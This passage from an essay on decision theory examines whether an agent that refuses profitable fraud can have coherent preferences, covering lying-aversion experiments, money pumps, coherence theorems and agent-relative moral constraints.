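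Dropping that part can lead an agent to choose an option that never pays more than the alternative and might pay less. Suppose *u* equals money and certainty adds 10, so a sure 100 is worth 110. A gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.01 is worth 101, so the agent takes the sure 100. If certainty instead subtracts 10, a sure 100 is worth 90, and the agent prefers a gamble with a 99 percent chance of 100 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, which is worth 99.

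In both cases the agent chooses an option that another one stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The same problem arises with other numbers. If *v* exceeds *u* at some outcome, we can mix that outcome with a tiny chance of something better. If *v* is below *u*, we can mix in a tiny chance of something worse. Since the gap between *v* and *u* stays the same as the chance shrinks, the agent must eventually choose a dominated option, unless the outcome was already the best or the worst available.

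Peter Fishburn published an axiomatic model in 1980 that attaches the disutility to the gamble rather than to the sure outcome. Diecidue and colleagues show that his further restrictions make it a special case of their model, so it violates dominance too. They report that Han Bleichrodt and Ulrich Schmidt later found a way to keep dominance by giving up transitivity, which is little better. These results may explain von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level". In *A Theory of the Gambling Effect* (2000), an earlier version of the work, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker concluded from the dominance violation that their model's main uses would be descriptive.

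### Whether a dislike of deceit has the same problem

If "contract won" and "contract lost" are the only outcomes, the honest bid is also dominated, because it wins only in S1 while the deceitful bid wins in S1 and S2. The additive model then permits the firm to choose a dominated option.

For the firm, though, the theorist can move the cost of 40 into the outcomes, and then neither independence nor dominance fails. This works because "won by deceit, for certain" describes something that could happen, for instance if the firm lied to a client who had no other bidders. It doesn't work for the gambler, because gambling is a feature of the whole range of things that might have occurred, while a lie either occurs or doesn't on each occasion.

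Some objections to deceit resemble the gambler's taste. Suppose the firm delegates the bid to an employee who will toss a coin and lie if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then 0.75. If the firm objects to actual lies, it subtracts 40 half the time, and the plan is worth 75 − 20 = 55, midway between the honest bid and the deceitful one. If it objects equally to any plan that *might* involve a lie, it subtracts the full 40, and the plan is worth 35. It would rather lie for certain than risk lying, even though it prefers not lying to lying. Repairing this with finer outcomes would require one like "bid honestly, under a plan that might have led to a lie", and no plan can produce that outcome for certain. The additive model is therefore much easier to defend for a firm that objects to lies than for one that objects to any risk of them.

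### Paying to avoid a lie

If people dislike lying itself, experimenters should be able to measure that dislike by varying what a lie earns, but it is hard to separate from concern about the lie's results. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) did this with a two-player game. The sender knows how much money options A and B would give each player. She tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver, who doesn't know the amounts, then chooses one. Option A is always better for the receiver, so a message recommending B is a lie.

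*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013), a later paper with the same main title, reports results from three treatments. Payments are in dollars, with the sender's first.

| Treatment | Option A | Option B | Senders who lied | Chose B as dictators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 52% | 91% |

A successful lie earns the sender one dollar in both of the first two treatments, but it costs the receiver one dollar in treatment 1 and ten in treatment 2. The share of lies falls by more than half from treatment 1 to treatment 2. A sender who weighed only her own gain against a fixed aversion to lying would behave the same way in both treatments, so many senders must care about what happens to the receiver.

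The last column comes from a second set of games, in which one player, the dictator, picks A or B and the other has no say. Receivers had followed the message about 80 percent of the time, so Gneezy carried out the dictators' choices with probability 0.8. The stakes and the odds are roughly the same in both games, but the dictator doesn't have to say anything false. In the three treatments, the share choosing B exceeds the share lying by 30, 25 and 39 percentage points. Concern for the other player's money cannot easily explain these gaps, because the other player stands to lose the same amount in both games.

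The gaps do not show how aversion to lying varies with the stakes. Dividing the share who lied by the share who wanted option B as dictators gives 55, 40 and 57 percent. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik, in *Would I Lie to You?* (2009), argued that Gneezy's data fit a population with just two types, people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the result. If so, the stakes affect who wants B, but not who is willing to lie for it. But a population in which a third would never lie and another third have a moderate aversion to lying could produce much the same table.

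### Guilt as an alternative explanation

Battigalli and colleagues explain the differences between treatments without any cost of lying. In their theory of simple guilt, the sender suffers when the receiver gets less than the sender believes she expected:

$$u_1 = \pi_1 - \theta \cdot \max(0,\ E_2 - \pi_2)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the players' payments, $E_2$ is what the receiver expected, and θ measures how prone the sender is to guilt. The sender doesn't know $E_2$, so she has to estimate the disappointment. Suppose she thinks the receiver is equally likely to expect any amount from 0 to 20 dollars. Her estimate of the disappointment from a payment of *x* is then (20 − *x*)²/40, which is 5.6 for a payment of 5 dollars, 4.9 for 6 dollars and 0.6 for 15 dollars.

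Lying therefore adds about 0.7 to the disappointment in treatment 1, and 5 in treatments 2 and 3. It earns the sender $1 in treatments 1 and 2, and $10 in treatment 3. She lies if θ is below about 1.4 in treatment 1, 0.2 in treatment 2 and 2 in treatment 3. If people differ in how prone they are to guilt, the theory predicts the fewest lies in treatment 2 and the most in treatment 3, which is what Gneezy found.

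Guilt also explains why some lies bother nobody. Battigalli and colleagues mention the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who says he never lies outside poker but who lied to an opponent about a hand he had just played. The opponent presumably expected a lie, so it could not disappoint him. A theory that people have a fixed aversion to false statements would have to explain why Hellmuth's aversion doesn't apply when he plays poker.

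A firm motivated only by this kind of guilt would object to one effect of deceit, that a client gets less than she expected, but it would have no preference about means. It would lie without hesitation to a client whose expectations were already low. Guilt also does not obviously explain the gap between the senders and the dictators, so Battigalli and colleagues add a dislike of lying as such. Some senders then tell the truth because they dislike lying, and receivers who know this expect more, which gives guilt-prone senders a further reason to be honest. Battigalli and colleagues also point to experiments by Sanjiv Erat and Gneezy in which many people seem unwilling to lie even when the lie would make everyone richer, which neither guilt nor kindness can explain.

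### Lying when nobody is deceived out of anything

The die-roll experiments described earlier remove the receiver. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008), who introduced the design, estimated that about 39 percent of subjects were honest and about a fifth lied as profitably as they could. Such estimates have to come from the pattern of reports. One roll in six should produce the lowest-paying number. If nobody lies to her own disadvantage, everyone who reports that number is honest, and multiplying their share of the reports by six gives an estimate of the share of honest people.

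About another 20 percent lied but claimed less than the maximum. A model in which people only dislike lying itself, and dislike every lie equally whatever its size, does not easily explain this, because a subject willing to lie might as well claim the maximum. Someone who wants to look honest has a reason to claim less, since a maximum claim is more suspicious.

Abeler and colleagues pool data from 429 treatment conditions and 270,616 decisions. To compare experiments with different payments, they rescale each report so that the lowest possible payment is −1, the average payment from honest reporting is 0 and the highest is +1. In a typical experiment with a top payment of one dollar, subjects take home 62 cents, about 12 more than they would by reporting honestly. The pattern holds over as many as 50 repetitions and looks very similar in almost a dozen studies where the money came from another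 subject rather than the experimenter.

Eleven of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered fit the pooled data. To choose between them, they ran new experiments with more than 1,600 subjects. They first varied the odds of a high-paying draw. A concern for reputation would make people lie more as those odds rise, because claiming a high draw then attracts less suspicion. Suppose that a fifth of those with a low draw claim a high one. If 10 percent of draws are high, 64 percent of the people who report a high draw are lying. If 60 percent of draws are high, only 12 percent of them are lying.

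In a second test, the experimenters asked subjects to read about a possible experiment and imagine one of two outcomes. This shifted subjects' beliefs about other people by more than 20 percentage points but hardly changed their own reports. The result counts against every model the experimenters considered in which people lie because they expect others to.

In the third test, a computer made the draw so that the experimenters could later check whether a report was true. They used a double-blind procedure to reassure subjects that a lie would have no material consequences. Subjects still exaggerated significantly less than when nobody could check. If they had minded only the lie itself, whether anyone could see it should have made no difference. The same treatment provided a fourth test. Some models predict that a few people will report less than they drew in order to look honest, but no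 subject did.

Abeler and colleagues fitted a simple version of one of the two surviving models and found that the wish to be honest and the wish to seem honest both mattered. These experiments are better evidence for a preference about means than Gneezy's game, because concern about a receiver's loss or disappointment can't explain the honesty in them.

The experiments also don't show much about whether people mind lying itself or profiting from a lie. A false report of a die roll always pays, so both kinds of subject behave the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need lies that sometimes fail, and would have to vary how often they fail while holding constant how much lying adds to the chance of success. Gneezy's receivers followed the message about 80 percent of the time, but he did not vary that rate between treatments.

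### Common preferences and rational ones

The data show that most people do not always submit the most profitable report when nobody can catch them, contrary to what economists long assumed. A utility function with a term for lying describes these people better, but this does not show that they are rational. Diecidue and colleagues mention an example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a majority of subjects choose a stochastically dominated gamble, and few people would conclude from this that the dominance principle is mistaken.

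The experiments do not test individual consistency very well either. To test whether a person's aversion to lying violates transitivity or independence, an experimenter has to observe several of her choices and know when she lied. The die-roll design deliberately conceals whether she lied, and a single message to a receiver is too little data. A model can reproduce the reports of a thousand subjects even if no utility function fits the preferences of many of them.

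Even a perfectly consistent subject would not settle whether honesty has value apart from its effects. A critic who thinks deceit is bad only because of its effects can say that honesty is a useful habit, which people keep following in a laboratory even though it does no good there. Someone who values honesty for itself can say that the subjects got what they wanted. Both expect the same reports, so more die rolls will not decide between them. It might help to explain the critic's argument to subjects and see whether they would still give up the money, although a subject who stood by her choice could be stubborn rather than right.

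## Whether caring about the past makes an agent exploitable

So far the firm has mostly made one choice at a time. In a series of choices, a lie told in the first is in the past by the second. If an agent lets the past affect its next choice, a shrewd trader might be able to exploit the agent.

### Hammond's argument

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node something outside its control, such as a coin flip, determines the branch. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each choice node it might reach.

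In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond used decision trees to argue for expected utility theory. He assumed that an agent's choice at a node depends only on what can still follow from there. He also assumed that if two differently shaped trees make the same outcomes achievable, the agent ends up with the same outcomes in both, and that the agent has a rule for every finite tree that can be built from the outcomes. Hammond called this approach consequentialism, but it is a view about rational choice, not the moral view of the same name.

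These assumptions lead to the independence axiom. Suppose an agent violates the axiom by preferring A to B but preferring an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C.

1. Someone tosses a coin. On tails the agent gets C, and on heads it chooses between A and B.
2. After heads, C can no longer follow, so the agent ignores it and chooses A. In this tree it therefore has an even chance of A or C.
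3. Now let the agent choose before the toss, between a gamble on A or C and a gamble on B or C. The achievable outcomes are the same as in the first tree, so it must again end up with an even chance of A or C.
4. But it prefers the other gamble.

An agent that violates independence therefore cannot satisfy Hammond's assumptions. Replacing the coin with an uncertain event, such as whether a rival is strong, gives a version of the sure-thing principle (P2). If we also assume that small changes in the odds do not abruptly make an acceptable choice unacceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility.

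Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restated the case in terms of regret, using an example of Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial until he realizes that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Buying the radio would be a mistake he could have foreseen, unlike losing a bet through bad luck. Hammond proves that preferences can keep an agent from making such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. An earlier plan does not matter in this theory, because only the agent's move at each node counts.

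### The mother's coin

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) denied that an agent has to ignore how it reached a node. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright, because a toss is fair. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them.

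The mother tosses the coin and the first child wins. The loser asks for another toss. If only what can still happen matters, she has reason to agree, because she can again give the treat to either child or toss the coin, and she preferred to toss last time. She would have the same reason after every result, so someone who charged her a penny per toss could keep taking her money.

Machina answers that a risk someone has already borne is used up but still relevant. The child who lost the toss has had his chance, so the mother can hand over the treat as planned, after paying for only one toss. In this case, she would be exploitable if she forgot the past.

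Bradley and Stefánsson add in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again only when the first child wins, the second child's overall chance rises from one half to three quarters.

They also consider a harder case, which we can adapt by giving the mother a third child. She can give this child the whole treat, or toss a coin to decide which of the other two gets a slightly smaller one. She may prefer the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, no chances are left to spread, and giving the third child the whole treat seems better.

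A myopic mother tosses the coin and then changes her mind. A sophisticated mother predicts that she would change her mind, so she skips the toss and gives the third child the treat. A resolute mother tosses the coin and sticks to her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. Isaac Levi instead treated an agent's later choices as things she predicts, so she cannot now choose a plan that she expects to abandon.

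Bradley and Stefánsson think a sophisticated mother can keep to the plan too. If having a fair chance is itself a benefit to a child, she would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result of the toss. Her best option after the toss is then to carry out the plan, and she can predict that she will. Following Włodek Rabinowicz, they call this "wise choice".

They don't defend every plan in this way. Some people prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones, and learning something partway through can make a known chance unknown. Bradley and Stefánsson see no lasting benefit in having faced a known chance earlier, so they don't think the agent should stick to the original bet. Fraud seems closer to the mother's toss, because the agent still got the money by fraud, however long ago that was.

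### Putting the past into the outcome

Hammond can reply much as Savage replied to Aumann, by including the toss in the outcome. "The first child gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the second child gets the treat after the mother ignored a toss". *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026), a summary of the 1988 paper, states that anything that ought to affect the decision has to count as a consequence, including regret, sunk costs and the decision process itself. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond praised it.

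If outcomes are described this way, the mother can give the first child the treat while considering only what could happen next. Hammond and Machina then agree about what she should do. Bradley and Stefánsson accept either way of modelling the case, though they suspect that the second follows the letter of Hammond's view but not its spirit.

In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek rejects this compromise. He argues that looking only forward is central to consequentialism, and that this is incompatible with describing outcomes in terms of fairness. Consequentialism would then exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, so he concludes that it is unacceptable as a requirement of rationality.

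Describing the past as part of the outcome also causes a technical problem. Hammond's agent needs a rule for every tree that anyone could build from the outcomes, including one that gives the first child the treat "after a fair toss" for certain, without any toss. This is as impossible as getting a million for certain by gambling, so the problem is worse for the mother than for an agent that objects to fraud.

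### Trying to pump an honest agent

The buyer whose preferences among three cars formed a cycle would presumably pay a little for each swap. After three swaps, she would have her original car and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss.

An agent might prefer 60 earned honestly to 100 gained by fraud, but prefer a gift of 100 to a gift of 60. If we record only the sums, it seems to prefer 60 to 100 and also 100 to 60. A trader with this record might hope to swap the agent's 100 for 60, then swap the 60 back for 100, charging a fee of 1 each time.

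To see why this fails, suppose that utility equals money except that each fraud the agent has ever committed costs it 50. If it has *m* in money and has committed *n* frauds, the value of its position is

$$V(m, n) = m - 50n$$

For an agent that starts with nothing, 60 earned honestly is worth 60, 100 gained by fraud is worth 50, and a gift of 100 is worth 100.

The agent would reject the trader's first offer. If its 100 was a gift, it won't swap it for 60, since neither sum involves fraud. If it got the 100 by fraud, it still won't swap, because giving up the money would not undo the fraud and would reduce the value of its position from 50 to 10. It preferred getting 60 honestly only while it could still avoid the fraud.

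No other series of trades will exploit the agent. The agent accepts a trade only if the trade increases *V*. If *n* is the same at the end as at the beginning, *V* can have increased only if *m* did. So the agent can never return to the same number of frauds with less money. It might lose a gamble it thought worth taking, but that is not a sure loss.

The proof would be trivial if each outcome included the agent's entire history, because then no position could recur. Here each outcome includes only the number of frauds, so the agent can return to an earlier position, but never poorer than before. The formula also treats frauds the same whenever they occur, which leaves out any conflict between the agent's present and later refusals.

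### Laundered money

A different agent cares only about the latest transfer. It subtracts 50 from the value of money it got by fraud, but subtracts nothing once it has exchanged that money for clean money. Suppose an accomplice offers it 95 in clean money for the fraudulent 100.

| Position | Value if every past fraud counts | Value if only the latest transfer counts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 earned honestly | 60 | 60 |
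| 100 gained by fraud | 50 | 50 |
| 95 in clean money, in exchange for the fraudulent 100 | 45 | 95 |

Without the accomplice, both agents would choose the honest 60. With the accomplice, the agent that forgets commits the fraud, because it foresees that paying a fee of 5 will leave it with a clean 95, to which it has no objection. A myopic version of this agent stays honest, because it compares 60 with 50 and doesn't consider what it could do with the 100 afterwards. The agent that counts every past fraud refuses, because exchanging the money would make its position worse.

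This is a serious loophole, but it is not a money pump. The agent still has a single ranking of positions, and every trade it accepts moves it up that ranking. A position now includes both how much money the agent has and whether the latest transfer was fraudulent. The accomplice could promise 95 and then offer only 51. The agent would accept, since 51 is more than 50, and would end up with less than the 60 it could have earned honestly. But it would have lost because it was wrong about the offer, since it would have chosen the honest 60 if it had expected 51.

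A money pump does appear if the agent forgets even faster. Suppose it enjoys honest work and adds 50 to the value of any wage on offer, but values money it already has at face value, however it got it. It gives up a gift of 100 for a job that pays 60, since it values the job at 110. It then gives up the 60 for a job that pays 20, which it values at 70. The agent has now given up 80 to do two honest jobs. It has been exploited only if its past work no longer matters to it, because then it got nothing it still values for the 80.

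### Forgone gains and sure losses

An agent that earns 60 honestly when it could have gained 100 by fraud is 40 poorer than it could have been, and after ten such choices it is 400 poorer. That may matter a great deal to the agent's owners, but forgoing a gain is not enough to make the agent exploitable.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) counts one strategy as dominated by another if it is worse in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none. Earning 60 honestly is not dominated by committing the fraud, because it brings in less money but is better in terms of honesty, which this agent also cares about. The agent could examine the whole decision tree in advance and still make the same choice, whereas Savage's car buyer admits his mistake as soon as he thinks about the price of the radio.

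To check whether an agent is giving up money for something it values, we can remove the fraud from the alternative. If both sums are obtained honestly, the agent takes 100 over 60. An agent that still took 60 would be giving up 40 for no reason it could recognise, unless it cared about some other difference between the two.

### Whether coherence theorems exist

Writers who make the coherence arguments that Shah criticised often appeal to "coherence theorems", but Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

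Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's refers to dominated strategies or sure losses. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments concern an agent's degrees of belief and place no constraints on its preferences. The complete class theorem does refer to dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

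In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thornley replies that the money pumps are arguments, not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent will behave. He concentrates on completeness, which requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness.

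Suppose an agent can't compare honest work for 60 with a share in a fraud that pays 100. It doesn't prefer either, but it isn't indifferent, because raising the honest wage by 1 would not make it prefer the work. It starts with a contract for honest work at 60 and trades this for the share in the fraud. Before the fraud takes place, it trades the share for a contract for honest work at 59. The agent might accept each trade, though together they leave it with honest work for 1 less than it started with.

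Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up 60 therefore refuses 59 and keeps its share in the fraud. He shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its later choices. Such an agent moves on to the second trade only if an option there is no worse than what it gave up.

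The policy works because the agent remembers what it turned down. This reliance on memory violates Hammond's assumption that only outcomes that are still possible matter, as does the behavior of the mother in Machina's example. Hammond's assumptions imply completeness only for agents that are not allowed to use their memories this way.

Defenders of coherence theorems who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* argued that Thornley's definition is too narrow. They prefer a looser one from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which counts any theorem showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeat has some corresponding kind of coherence. They also asked for a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion.

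Part of this dispute is about what counts as a theorem. Even the looser definition doesn't specify what counts as self-defeat for an agent that cares about more than money, so it doesn't show that refusing a profitable fraud is self-defeating. The agent with value *V* also has complete preferences, so it doesn't need Thornley's policy.

### Dominated acts under Savage's axioms

An agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms may still be indifferent between an act and one that is better in every state. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* derives this result from two features of Savage's theory. The axioms require infinitely many states, and Savage counted every set of states as an event (the *universal domain*).

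Suppose we can number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms then give each state a probability of zero, although together the states have a probability of 1. Let one act pay 100 in every state, and let a second act pay 100 + 1/*n* in state *n*, so that the second act pays more whatever happens.

The first thousand states together have a probability of zero, so we can ignore them when comparing the acts' expected utilities. In every other state, the second act pays more than the first, but by less than a thousandth. If we ignore the first million states instead, the difference is less than a millionth. We can make this bound as small as we like, so the expected utilities are equal. The agent is therefore indifferent between the acts and might swap the second for the first, even though this would leave it poorer in every state.

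The essay's author notes that this is not a money pump, because an indifferent agent may or may not make the swap. When there are too many states to number, the proof also needs an extra axiom of set theory. A commenter replied that the example depends on letting infinitely many events of probability zero combine into an event of positive probability. The author agreed that the problem disappears if the theory forbids this, but then not every set of states can count as an event.

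That seems a minor drawback for most practical purposes. The result is a good reason not to say that Savage's axioms guarantee protection from dominated acts, but it does not give a trader an obvious way to take money from a firm bidding for contracts.

### Why an agent might tolerate exploitability

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be exploitable. Bales thinks the money pump for completeness probably works if the aim is only to model how such a system behaves. But no such argument exists for continuity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires it to give up B for a chance of A when the risk of getting C instead is small enough.

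An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of something terrible, and also pay a penny to remove a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The agent doesn't suffer a sure loss, because it gets something for its penny, however little.

Bales also doubts that a capable system would avoid every money pump. A pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the right trades. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose money to people who threaten it, lie to it or know more about the stock market. Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that could go into something more useful, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world may be computationally intractable.

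As evidence, he notes that companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards can have cyclic preferences. Three directors with transitive preferences can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X by majority vote. A system with cyclic preferences may not even want a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a transitive successor might pay to swap C for A, which the original system would see as paying for a worse outcome.

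Finally, Bales raises the triviality objection. He concludes that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximisers, especially where somebody is likely to try to exploit them. This is plausible, and it is compatible with an agent objecting to fraud. The agent that subtracts 50 for every fraud it has committed is already an expected utility maximiser, and it still chooses the 60 it can get honestly.

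## Refusing to lie versus minimising lies

An agent that subtracts 50 from an outcome's value for every fraud it has ever committed is safe from money pumps, but it would commit one fraud today to stop itself from committing two next month. Many people who refuse to deceive would reject that trade, because they see honesty as a limit on what they do rather than a goal of committing as few frauds as possible.

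The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. As Brown explains in *Consequentialize This* (2011), Nozick imagined a "utilitarianism of rights", which replaces the goal of maximising happiness with that of minimising violations of rights. He objected that rights act as side constraints, so a person must not violate one even when doing so would reduce total violations. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can save ten innocent people from a riot by executing one innocent person. On Nozick's view the sheriff must not do it, even if the rioters would violate more people's rights than he would.

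Scheffler (1985) called limits of this kind agent-centred restrictions and thought they seem paradoxical. If lying is so bad that nobody may do it, it is hard to see why nobody may tell one lie to prevent five others.

### One lie for five

Suppose an agency is about to hold five tenders, and will cancel them all if the firm falsely reports an error in the paperwork. In one version, a different rival would lie in each tender. In the other, the firm knows it would give in to pressure and lie in all five itself. All the lies are equally serious, and the false report would not affect the firm's profits.

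Here are three utility functions for the firm, each of which subtracts 1 for every lie it counts:

| What the firm counts | Rivals would lie: lie now | Rivals would lie: refuse | Firm would lie: lie now | Firm would lie: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's lies | −1 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Its own lies, at any time | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Its own lies now | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A firm that counts everyone's lies makes the false report whether this would prevent its rivals' lies or its own later ones. A firm that counts all its own lies, but not its rivals', refuses in the first case and makes the report in the second. Only a firm that counts just the lie it would be telling now refuses in both cases.

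*Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) follows Derek Parfit in calling a rule agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aim and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. "Minimise lying" is agent-neutral, while "Do not lie" is agent-relative because it gives the firm the aim that *the firm* does not lie and a rival the aim that *the rival* does not. A rule is also time-relative if it gives the same agent different aims at different times, as the third utility function does.

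These functions need not be so extreme. If the firm counts its present lie as ten times as bad as any other, it will not lie to prevent five other lies but will lie to prevent eleven. It will refuse absolutely only if it counts the present lie as worse than any number of others.

Some philosophers have tried to explain the refusal with an aim that everyone shares. Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya argued that killing someone to prevent more killings is a different kind of act from killing for revenge, and that everyone could give priority to minimising the first kind. The same could be true of lying to prevent lies. Hammerton replies that this doesn't cover every case. Suppose the firm can prevent either itself or a rival from lying for profit, but not both. Someone who accepts a constraint against lying will say that the firm should prevent its own lie. The shared aim doesn't imply this, because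 neither lie is told to prevent others.

### Preventing one's own later lies

People agree less about the version in which the five lies would be the firm's own. Hammerton discusses a parallel case about a man called Raskolnikov, whose homicidal urges will soon lead him to kill several people unless he kills one now, perhaps because he would then go straight to prison.

On one view, he should kill the one. The rule against killing gives him the aim of not killing, and if he cannot avoid killing altogether, he should kill as few people as possible. On the other view, he must not kill anyone now. If saving several people from another murderer would not justify killing an innocent person, it is unclear why saving them from his own future self would. Killing only when it reduces his own total also seems to show more concern for his own record than for his victim.

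*The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* rejects the idea that an agent may violate a constraint to minimise its own violations, and proposes a constraint relative to both agents and times. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* defends violating a constraint to minimise one's own violations. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) defines a constraint as a ban on performing an act even to prevent two or more *others* from performing comparable acts, which does not settle Raskolnikov's case.

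Parfit thought we should treat "I" and "now" alike, since an agent deciding what to do asks "What should *I* do *now*?" If he was right, the second utility function is unstable, because it singles out the firm but not the present. Hammerton doubts that the analogy can support a time-relative constraint. "Here" works much like "I" and "now", so the argument would also require a place-relative constraint, and hardly anyone thinks that a lie told here matters more to an agent than the same lie told elsewhere.

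The argument about clean hands seems stronger. If a firm objects to deceit because of what deceit does to the client, it has the same reason not to deceive this client whether the later lies would be its own or a rival's. But if the firm mainly cares about its own record, it makes sense to minimise its lies.

### Turning constraints into rankings

The second and third utility functions both include a refusal to lie in a ranking of outcomes, which philosophers call consequentialising. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore describes the method as taking whatever a theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and making it relevant to how good the outcome is. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, uses the example of promises. If a theory forbids breaking them, the theorist counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, she gives that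 consequence lexical priority, so other considerations only break ties.

The ranking usually has to be relative to the agent, an idea that Hammerton traces to Sen's 1982 article "Rights and Agency". An outcome can be worse *relative to* an agent without being worse *for* her. Suppose a murderer will kill Azra and someone else unless Azra kills an innocent stranger. Killing the stranger is better for Azra, since she survives, but it may be worse relative to her, since she would be the killer.

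A theorist who ranks outcomes relative to agents and times can match most moral views that contain constraints. Jennie Louise concluded in 2004 that everyone is now under "the consequentialist umbrella", and that the remaining question is whether value is neutral or relative. Dreier likewise thought the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

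Brown tested how far the method can go. In his model, an agent *i* chooses from a finite set *A* of possible worlds, each the outcome of one act, and a moral theory says which of them it is right to choose, written *R*ᵢ(*A*). The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that the right options are always the best ones in that ranking. Brown proves that this is true if and only if the theory satisfies three conditions:

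- **Agent neutrality:** two agents who face the same set of worlds have the same right options, so *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*).
- **No moral dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one right option.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice that includes *x*.

Brown ranks *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is right when only these two worlds are available. The main task is to show that this ranking is transitive. Suppose *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is wrong when the only alternative is *x*. By dominance, *z* is also wrong when all three are available. If *y* were right in that choice, dominance would make *z* wrong when the only alternative is *y*. But *z* is right in that case, so *y* must be wrong when all three are available. The same reasoning shows that *x* is wrong too. No option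 is right, which violates the second condition.

A side constraint against lying violates agent neutrality. Suppose that only the firm lies in one world and only a rival lies in another. Under the constraint, the firm must choose the second world and the rival must choose the first, so no single ranking can fit both choices.

An obvious reply is to rank pairs of a world and an agent instead of worlds alone. Brown agrees that such a ranking can fit the constraint, but objects that many others fit it equally well. Nobody has to choose between the first world from the firm's position and the second world from the rival's, so a theorist can reverse the order of those two pairs without changing what anyone ought to do. Brown concludes that a side constraint gives each agent something different to maximise, and that there is no such thing as *the* good. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of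 View* disputes this, arguing that agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints if it assesses states of affairs in first-personal terms.

This dispute matters for whether a moral theory counts as "consequentialism", but less for whether a firm has consistent preferences. Agent neutrality compares two agents, and representing one firm's preferences at one time requires only that firm's ranking. The other two conditions do restrict a single agent.

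Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a form of utilitarianism that requires an act to produce at least 80 percent of the highest available total of well-being. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, an act must produce at least 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, an act must produce only 80. The option worth 80 is then right, although the one worth 100 is still available.

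### Disagreements between agents and over time

When rankings are agent-relative, two agents can understand each other perfectly and still want different outcomes. Hammerton stresses that each must accept the other's ranking as correct for the other. If a rival refuses to tell one lie that would have kept the firm from telling three, the firm must agree that the rival acted rightly, even though it would have preferred the rival to lie.

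Two honest agents can defeat their own aims if each tries to minimise only its own lies. Suppose each of two firms can tell one lie now that would stop the other from telling two later. Each firm tells fewer lies if it refuses, whatever the other does. So both refuse and each tells two lies later, whereas each would have told only one if both had lied now.

The third utility function creates a similar conflict between a firm and its later self. In the five-tenders case, the firm refuses to make the false report on Monday, and on Friday it faces the first tender in which it will lie. The firm's ranking on Friday gives no weight to a lie told on Monday, and making the false report would have prevented Friday's lie, so the firm now wishes it had made it.

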